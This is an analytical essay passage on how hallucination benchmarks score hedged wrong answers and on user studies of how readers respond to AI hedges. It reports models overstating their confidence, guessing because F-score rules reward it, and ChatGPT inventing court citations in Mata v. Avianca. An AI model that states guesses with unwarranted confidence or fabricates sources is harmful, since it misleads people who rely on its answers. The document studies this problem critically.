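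*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, is the hardest case to classify. It tests whether models hold back when a question has no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the question states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. It defines abstention as refraining from a direct answer, for instance by "communicating uncertainty or caveats". The hedged title communicates uncertainty and also answers directly, so a judge could classify it as an abstention or as an answer. If the judge calls it an abstention, nobody checks whether the title is right, because the accuracy check covers only responses that did not abstain.

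The table applies the five sets of rules to three responses about Adam Kalai's dissertation.

| Benchmark | "I think it was 'Boosting…', but I am not sure." (wrong) | "I think it was 'Probabilistic…', but I am not sure." (right) | "I don't know, but it could have been either." (names both titles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA Verified | Incorrect | Correct | Not attempted |
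| AA-Omniscience | Probably incorrect | Probably correct | Not attempted |
| HalluLens | Hallucination | Correct | Unclear |
| AbstentionBench | Abstention or incorrect | Abstention or correct | Probably abstention |

No column has the same result in every row. None of the benchmarks has a separate category for hedged errors, the category most needed to apply the confident-error definition.

### Graders are least reliable on hedges

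Haas and colleagues had a model grade each response ten times using OpenAI's original instructions, then read the responses whose grades varied most. One of the four patterns they found was soft refusals and hedges. For example, one question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The model being tested replied that he had been there a very long time but that the series gave no exact number. The reference answer is seven years, and the grader was inconsistent about whether this reply counted as an attempt.

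Wei and colleagues had reported a more reassuring result, disagreeing with only two of the grades on the 300 responses they read. The two findings are compatible if most of those responses were plain answers or plain refusals, which are easy to grade. A model trained to hedge would produce many more responses that are hard to grade.

Researchers also rewrite the grading rules, sometimes in ways that change the definition. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* kept OpenAI's sentence about hedged errors when grading SimpleQA answers. *Cortex* (2026) used shorter instructions that leave the sentence out. It describes its "not attempted" grade as including uncertainty, but the instructions mention only not knowing, refusing and being too vague. Under those instructions, the hedged wrong title could be graded either "incorrect" or "not attempted". Two papers can therefore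 both report SimpleQA scores but count hedged errors differently.

A second task in HalluLens comes closest to grading hedges by their strength. It asks models about animals, medicines and other things that do not exist, and a judge decides whether the model "believes" in them. In one of the judge's examples, a model writes that a made-up species "appears to be a species of caddisfly" and then describes caddisflies, which counts as belief despite the word "appears". In another, a model writes that a made-up medicine "seems to be a specific medication" but is not judged to believe in it, because it warns that the name is not widely recognised. The judge has no stated rule for separating these cases, but the examples fit the idea that a warning matters only if it is strong enough for a reader to notice.

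### Which model wins depends on the cost of an error

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini show how much a ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Haas and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA Verified without web search. The first three rows of the table below give the results, and the remaining rows show the scores under four different rules.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 23.0% | 17.3% |
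| Wrong | 73.5% | 23.1% |
| Not attempted | 3.5% | 59.6% |
| Plain accuracy | **23.0** | 17.3 |
| F-score | 23.4 | **24.6** |
| Each error costs 1 point | −50.5 | **−5.8** |
| Each error costs 9 points | −638.5 | **−190.6** |

The older model, o4-mini, does better only on plain accuracy. Out of every 100 questions, it gets 5.7 more right than GPT-5 Mini but makes 50.4 more errors. GPT-5 Mini therefore scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.11 points. Under the threshold rule described earlier, that penalty suits a reader who would act on an answer with a 10 percent chance of being right, and few readers would accept so low a chance. But with a penalty of 1 point or more, both models score below zero, and a program that never answered would beat them.

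The *F-score*, which SimpleQA uses as its single overall measure, is meant to balance accuracy against caution. It is the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions not attempted,

F = 2*c* ÷ (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

Wei and colleagues point out a loophole, which they credit to Adam Kalai: a model always gains by guessing when it has a better than even chance of being right. Guessing can also help at lower odds. If a model answers one question it would otherwise have skipped, the bottom of the fraction grows by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and the top grows by 2 if it is right. If the chance of being right is *p*, the top grows by 2*p* on average, so the expected score rises whenever *p* is greater than half the model's current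 F-score.

For o4-mini, that threshold is about 12 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest F-score on SimpleQA Verified at 55.6, it is about 28 percent. The F-score therefore rewards less certain guesses from models that know less. This helps explain why GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had almost equal F-scores in the original SimpleQA paper, at 8.6 and 8.2, even though GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 90.5 percent of questions and Claude on only 19.6 percent. Claude also had 3.5 percentage points fewer right answers, which was enough to roughly cancel out the benefit of 71 points fewer errors.

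None of these scores shows which model makes fewer *confident* errors, because some of o4-mini's wrong answers may have been hedged. If it had hedged 69 percent of them and GPT-5 Mini had hedged none, the two would have made the same number of confident errors. That much hedging seems unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the published results. The "Hedged" column in those results gives the share of questions not attempted, and a hedged wrong title is counted in the "Attempted" column.

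### Three hallucination rates from the same answers

Benchmarks that count the same answers as wrong can still report very different hallucination rates, because they divide the number of errors by different totals. HalluLens divides by the number of questions the model attempted, while AA-Omniscience divides by the number the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. The next table applies both formulas to the two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA Verified.

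| Errors as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74% | 23% |
| Questions attempted (HalluLens) | 76% | 57% |
| Questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 95% | 28% |

A newspaper could accurately report GPT-5 Mini's hallucination rate as 23, 28 or 57 percent. The 57 percent figure is the most useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. The 28 percent figure describes how the model behaves when it doesn't answer correctly, which is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether it bluffs.

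The choice can also reverse a ranking. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 percent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26 percent, so it was wrong on about 22 percent of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36 percent correctly, and its overall score implies that it was wrong on about 31 percent, for a hallucination rate of about 49 percent. Haiku looks much safer by hallucination rate. But if we leave aside partially correct answers, about 58 percent of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 46 percent for Opus.

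### Accuracy and caution in the 2025 results

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues plotted SimpleQA Verified results to support their claim that models cannot avoid errors without losing right answers. Most models answered nearly every question and made many errors. A few abstained often and gave far fewer right answers. No model was both right on most questions and rarely wrong.

Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5 percent of the questions and was right on only 54.1 percent of those it attempted. GPT-5 attempted 94.6 percent and was right on nearly the same share of them, 53.8 percent. Opus 4 may have been able to answer far fewer of the questions, in which case it had to be much more selective to reach the same accuracy. A comparison between different models can't separate how many questions a model can answer from how well it picks which ones to attempt. Separating the two would take a full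 curve for each model, plotting right answers lost against errors avoided.

The AA-Omniscience results from November 2025 show a similar split on harder, more professional questions. They are a fairer test of caution, because models were told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. The overall score, the *Omniscience Index*, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three of the 36 models (Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4) scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

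Some of those results suggest that models could have made fewer errors without giving fewer correct answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 percent and Grok 4's was 64 percent, so GPT-5 made errors on about 49 percent of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39 percent. The two models may have known different things, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 could have matched Grok 4's error rate. Still, at least part of the gap between accuracy and caution probably reflects how developers trained their models rather than a fixed inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

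Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models knew more but did not consistently hallucinate less. This fits Yona and colleagues' view that most progress has come from adding knowledge. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores for these 2025 systems cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24 percent on average. The models often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. If the reader sees only the final answer, this is a confident error. Making the model larger had almost no effect on abstention. A carefully written prompt helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting can solve the underlying problem.

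### What developers ask for and what they reward

Benchmark developers often say how a model should behave when it is unsure, but their scoring does not always reward that behaviour. OpenAI's SimpleQA paper describes an ideal model that gets as many questions right as it can "while not attempting the questions for which it is not confident". Yet the paper's main score favours guessing even when the chance of being right is well below 50%. Wei and colleagues also offer an alternative score with a fixed penalty for each error, but they leave the size of the penalty to the user.

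Kalai and colleagues argued that developers should change how the leading benchmarks are scored, because adding another hallucination test would have little influence while the others kept rewarding guesses. Their threshold rule would reward a model for abstaining but not for hedging.

The mismatch is clearest at Google. Gal Yona is the first author of the 2026 paper that defends the confident-error definition and the second author of SimpleQA Verified, which counts a hedged error as an error. The 2026 paper also recommends summary scores such as the F-score and the Omniscience Index, neither of which takes hedges into account. If Google trained a model to hedge as Yona and colleagues propose, but the model still committed to the same answers, its score on SimpleQA Verified would stay the same. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure what a model knows, as SimpleQA Verified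 was, because a hedge adds no knowledge. But then the benchmark can't also measure hallucination as the 2026 paper defines it.

Meta's two benchmarks treat hedged answers differently. Bang and colleagues think a model should ideally recognise what it doesn't know and abstain, and their short-answer test gives no credit for a hedged guess. AbstentionBench counts a response with caveats as a form of abstention, at least if the model stops short of a direct answer. Its main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, so a model that added strong caveats to everything could do very well. *Precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, would reveal the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues measured precision too, but concentrated on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained without good reason.

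Wei and colleagues at OpenAI measured stated confidence separately from the grades by asking models for a best guess and a percentage. The models consistently overstated their confidence, the smaller ones more than the larger. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most frequent answer with how often that answer was right. For o1-preview, the two were roughly equal. This is encouraging for faithful uncertainty, because hedges that matched the model's consistency would also have roughly matched its accuracy, at least for questions of this kind. The other models' more consistent answers were also more accurate, though the match was less close. These results appear in charts beside the main scores and do not affect a model's F-score.

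To count confident errors, graders would have to record whether each answer, right or wrong, was hedged. Suppose three models give the same 40 right and 60 wrong answers to 100 questions. One hedges none of its answers, one hedges mostly the wrong ones, and one hedges all of them.

| | Hedges nothing | Hedges selectively | Hedges everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stated flatly | 40 | 32 | 0 |
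| Right, hedged | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | 45 | 60 |
| Wrong, stated flatly | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models get the same F-score. The model that hedges everything would rank first if a benchmark counted only confident errors. But only the selective hedger's wording separates its answers into a mostly right group (32 of 47) and a mostly wrong group (45 of 53). A benchmark can show this only if it reports the hedged right answers as well as the hedged wrong ones.

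## Studies of how people respond to hedged answers

A hedge protects a reader from a wrong answer only if she notices it and acts differently because of it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on 210 people with recordings of a puzzle. In each recording, a person who could see the finished pattern told an AI system which piece to place and where. The system then placed a piece and confirmed the move in a short message. Participants took the instructor's point of view and judged whether the system had picked the right piece.

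Participants accepted 78 percent of the wrong moves when they had only the system's usual message, and they could not tell wrong moves from right ones (AUROC 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge only to messages about wrong moves. Participants now accepted 36 percent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 percent of the right ones. The descriptions explain some of the improvement, but Poelitz and colleagues attribute more of it to the hedges.

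The researchers could hedge only the wrong moves because they knew the answers. In another version, they placed the same hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high. That uncertainty separated right moves from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). Participants deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

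### Hedges placed at random

An earlier experiment found that hedges can help even when they are unrelated to whether an answer is right. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. (These researchers are separate from the two Kim groups discussed earlier.) Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

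One group saw AI answers without hedges. A second saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

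| Group | Participants | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could have been due to chance. The next table, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, shows how often participants agreed with the system when it was right and when it was wrong.

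| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and with right answers by 3. People still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers that had a first-person hedge. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement more, by 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones. Both kinds of hedge therefore reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, though the differences are modest and this analysis was exploratory.

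First-person hedges may also have made people more careful about answers that had no hedge. Participants in the group that saw first-person hedges agreed with 56 percent of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67 percent in the group that never saw a hedge.

A random hedge doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it must have helped in some other way, most likely by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. A search can expose a wrong answer and confirm a right one, so a careful reader who sees a hedge on a right answer loses some time but will seldom reject the answer. In the puzzle study, participants who saw only the messages could not inspect the piece, so a hedge could help them only if it was on a wrong move.

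In the medical study, accuracy was 9 points higher in the first-person group than in the group that saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues describe the study as showing that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy, which is true within the first-person group, where accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged answers. The benefit of hedging would probably be smaller with a better system, because this one was wrong half the time and people did best without it.

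### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

A reader can fully understand a hedge and still be unable to improve on the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), showed this in experiments with 301 people. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer, usually followed by an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

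The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about errors that was missing from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that always matched the two. For these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

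However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. The task required an answer, so participants who correctly doubted the model could only guess. Outside the laboratory, they might look up the answer or decide not to act on the model's answer, and the hedge would then be more useful than this experiment could show.

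Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with nine words for a bare hedge and answer. A model that writes "I am not sure" and then gives a long explanation of its answer may therefore make that warning less effective.

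### What readers take a phrase to mean

The confident-error definition assumes that people take an unhedged answer as a sign of confidence, even from a machine. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing 25 Americans questions about obscure capital cities along with the opening words of an AI agent's reply. Participants then decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90 percent of the time after expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's", and just as often after a plain "The answer is". After expressions of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time.

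Participants had only the wording to judge by, so the task probably exaggerates how much wording matters. But the results don't suggest that people discount an unhedged statement because a machine made it.

Zhou and colleagues found that people agreed much less about phrases that fall between certainty and doubt. Some participants relied on answers containing these phrases, and others did not. "Probably" seems to belong in this middle range. An editor and her assistant could both understand that "probably" means less than certain, yet one might print the title while the other went to the library to check it. None of these experiments measured what probability readers attach to the word, so they can't show how much the editor's and assistant's estimates would differ.

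The wording of a hedge also affects where readers think the doubt comes from. Kim, Liao and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty. Of those who saw "I'm not sure", 21 percent blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7 percent of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. This resembles the philosophers' distinction between hedges that report a weak attitude and hedges that point to weak evidence. A model that writes "It's unclear" about a fact it has failed to learn could lead readers to think that nobody knows the answer.

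### Numbers instead of words

A percentage removes the disagreement about what "probably" means. It should especially help a reader like the collector in the earlier example, who needs to know whether confidence in an answer is above or below 80 percent. The evidence on whether numbers improve people's decisions is mixed. Kim, Liao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and co-authors in which displaying a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance. Poelitz and colleagues cite another, by Zhang and co-authors, in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions overall. The participants struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they could do little to improve on its answers when its confidence was low.

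In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed some of their 192 participants a single numerical uncertainty score beside each of the model's answers to medical questions. These participants were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no score, but they were no more likely to agree with the model and not reliably more accurate.

These experiments don't show whether numbers work better than words, because none of them tested the same answers with the same confidence expressed both ways. A fair comparison would also have to measure both interpretations and decisions. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) proposes that people may act less rationally on a phrase than on a number even when they interpret the phrase correctly. If so, asking people what "probably" means would not fully show how the word affects their decisions.

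Kim, Liao and colleagues point out that people often prefer words to numbers, and that even experts misread numbers. A model could give both, as in "probably (about 70 percent)", if the number is accurate.

### Whether readers stop noticing

People pay less attention to computer security warnings as they see more of them, according to earlier research cited in *Safety Nudges* (2026). *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that the same may happen with the standard disclaimers on many AI responses, and that some readers may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Kim, Liao and colleagues found no such increase in trust with their hedges, but these appeared on only half of the answers, unlike a blanket disclaimer.

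Repetition alone does not make people ignore a hedge. Zhou and colleagues had 25 new participants play 50 rounds in which the agent hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong one, and learned the result each time. They relied on 7 percent of hedged answers in the early rounds and almost none after about 20 rounds.

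Those conditions were ideal for learning, because the hedges were always informative and every mistake had an immediate consequence. A chatbot user may not discover an error for weeks, and a disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help her learn which answers to doubt. She would probably stop reading it, as Yona and colleagues' argument about uniform hedging implies, but none of these experiments followed people who saw the same warning on every answer over a long period. Disclaimers may help, at least at first. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and co-authors in which statements about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

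Confident errors can also make later hedges less useful. In another version of the game, the agent expressed certainty in five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and hedged correctly after that. Participants made the right decision in 76 percent of the early rounds and only 86 percent of the later ones. When the agent instead hedged five right answers early on, the figures were 66 percent and 98 percent. With 25 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in recovery supports treating confident errors as a more serious fault than unnecessary hedges.

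### The preference for confident answers

Participants in the medical study who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future, and one called it "very non-committal in its answers". This is a real drawback for a company that wants people to come back. But the system was wrong half the time, so it was sensible to want to use it less. Impersonal hedges didn't make people less willing to use the system, but they also did less to improve accuracy.

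The objection is stronger if developers train models on people's preferences. In the usual method, people choose between pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues examined each stage, using models and data available in 2023:

- In the preference data, 5.02 percent of the rejected texts contained expressions of uncertainty, compared with 4.47 percent of the chosen ones.
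- An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty −1.86.
- GPT and Llama 2 models that had been through this training expressed certainty more often than doubt, whereas the base models did the opposite.

Given these results, preference training probably discourages hedging. The reward model scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones, and human raters preferred them too, so the results don't show that people want exaggerated confidence. The human raters' bias against hedges was slight, and part of it could be due to the content of the answers. A response that says "I'm not sure" may also be less complete or less accurate, and the comparison did not control for that.

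Raters' preference for *MetaFaith*'s more elaborate prompts suggests that people's reactions also depend on how a model hedges. Developers could look for hedges that people find acceptable, or teach raters to reward hedges on doubtful answers. If they reward whatever raters like at first sight, they may train models to drop warnings that would have helped those same people later.

### Attaching the hedge to one detail

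One reply to the objection is that a model can hedge only the uncertain parts of an answer. It could write, "Adam Kalai finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, but I am not sure of the title of his dissertation." A coding assistant could flag the one line that calls a function that may not exist. The reader then gets a confident answer where confidence is justified and knows what to check. *U-Lens* (2026) takes a similar approach to long answers, helping users locate, assess and respond to the uncertain parts.

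The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues suggests that giving people more precise information about uncertainty can backfire. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no information about uncertainty, and others saw a single score. One group saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and another saw individual words shaded red, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

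Word-by-word shading made people *more* likely to agree with the model. Scores for each reasoning step did not change agreement, but people who saw them searched the web and checked the supplied links less, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the difficulty of the questions may have been partly responsible.

Perhaps readers assumed that the unshaded words had been checked. If so, a hedge on one detail could make the rest of the answer look more reliable than it is. This would be especially problematic for errors a model makes consistently, because a model that hedged faithfully would leave them unmarked.

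But the shading was a poor substitute for a well-placed hedge. It showed the probability the model assigned to each word, which can be low simply because there are several good ways to phrase a sentence. Citing research on code completion by Vasconcelos and co-authors, Kim, Liao and colleagues similarly argue that these probabilities may not match what users mean by uncertainty. The displays also differed in design as well as detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. It gives good reason to doubt heat maps, but it didn't test a sentence that names one doubtful date and tells the reader to check it.

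### The invented court citations

In 2023, a lawyer in the American case of *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief containing fake judicial opinions generated by ChatGPT. Kim, Liao and colleagues use the case to show the danger of relying too much on such systems. The error would have been easy to find, because anyone can look up a citation in a legal database. A hedged answer would have been enough to prevent the mistake if it had led the lawyer to check.

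Steyvers and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, note that developers had already warned people not to accept their models' output uncritically. This general warning was not enough, because it applied equally to every answer and gave a lawyer no particular reason to suspect that a named case with a court and a date did not exist.

An ordinary hedge could also have failed. Suppose ChatGPT had written, "I think these cases support your argument, but I am not sure." A lawyer would naturally take the doubt to be about whether the cases were relevant or persuasive, since lawyers routinely argue about that. He could have decided the argument was worth trying and filed the same brief. The answer would pass the any-hedge standard, but the hedge would not cover the key false claim, that the cases existed.

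Citations can weaken the effect of a hedge. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which users tended to trust answers with references, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites research in which citations increased trust despite weak support. In the medical study, participants opened a link for only about a third of the answers. One participant said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the system, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

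A numerical confidence estimate would not have been much better. Suppose a model gives six citations and accurately describes each as 90 percent likely to be real. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are real is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. A lawyer who trusted the estimate and filed all six would have about a 47 percent chance of citing at least one invented case. With stakes this high, every citation needs to be checked, whatever confidence the model reports.

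The most promising qualification would identify the doubtful claim and explain what to do about it: "I have not confirmed that any of these cases exist. Look up each one before you cite it." A lawyer would be unlikely to mistake this for doubt about the legal argument and could act on it in minutes. But it might not have worked. Participants in the medical study reported searching the web for only about a third of the answers with a first-person hedge. They were members of the public answering questions for a small payment. A lawyer has far more reason to check, but the lawyer in this case already had that reason and filed the brief anyway. A tool that searched a legal database and withheld any case it couldn't find would not depend on the lawyer heeding a warning.
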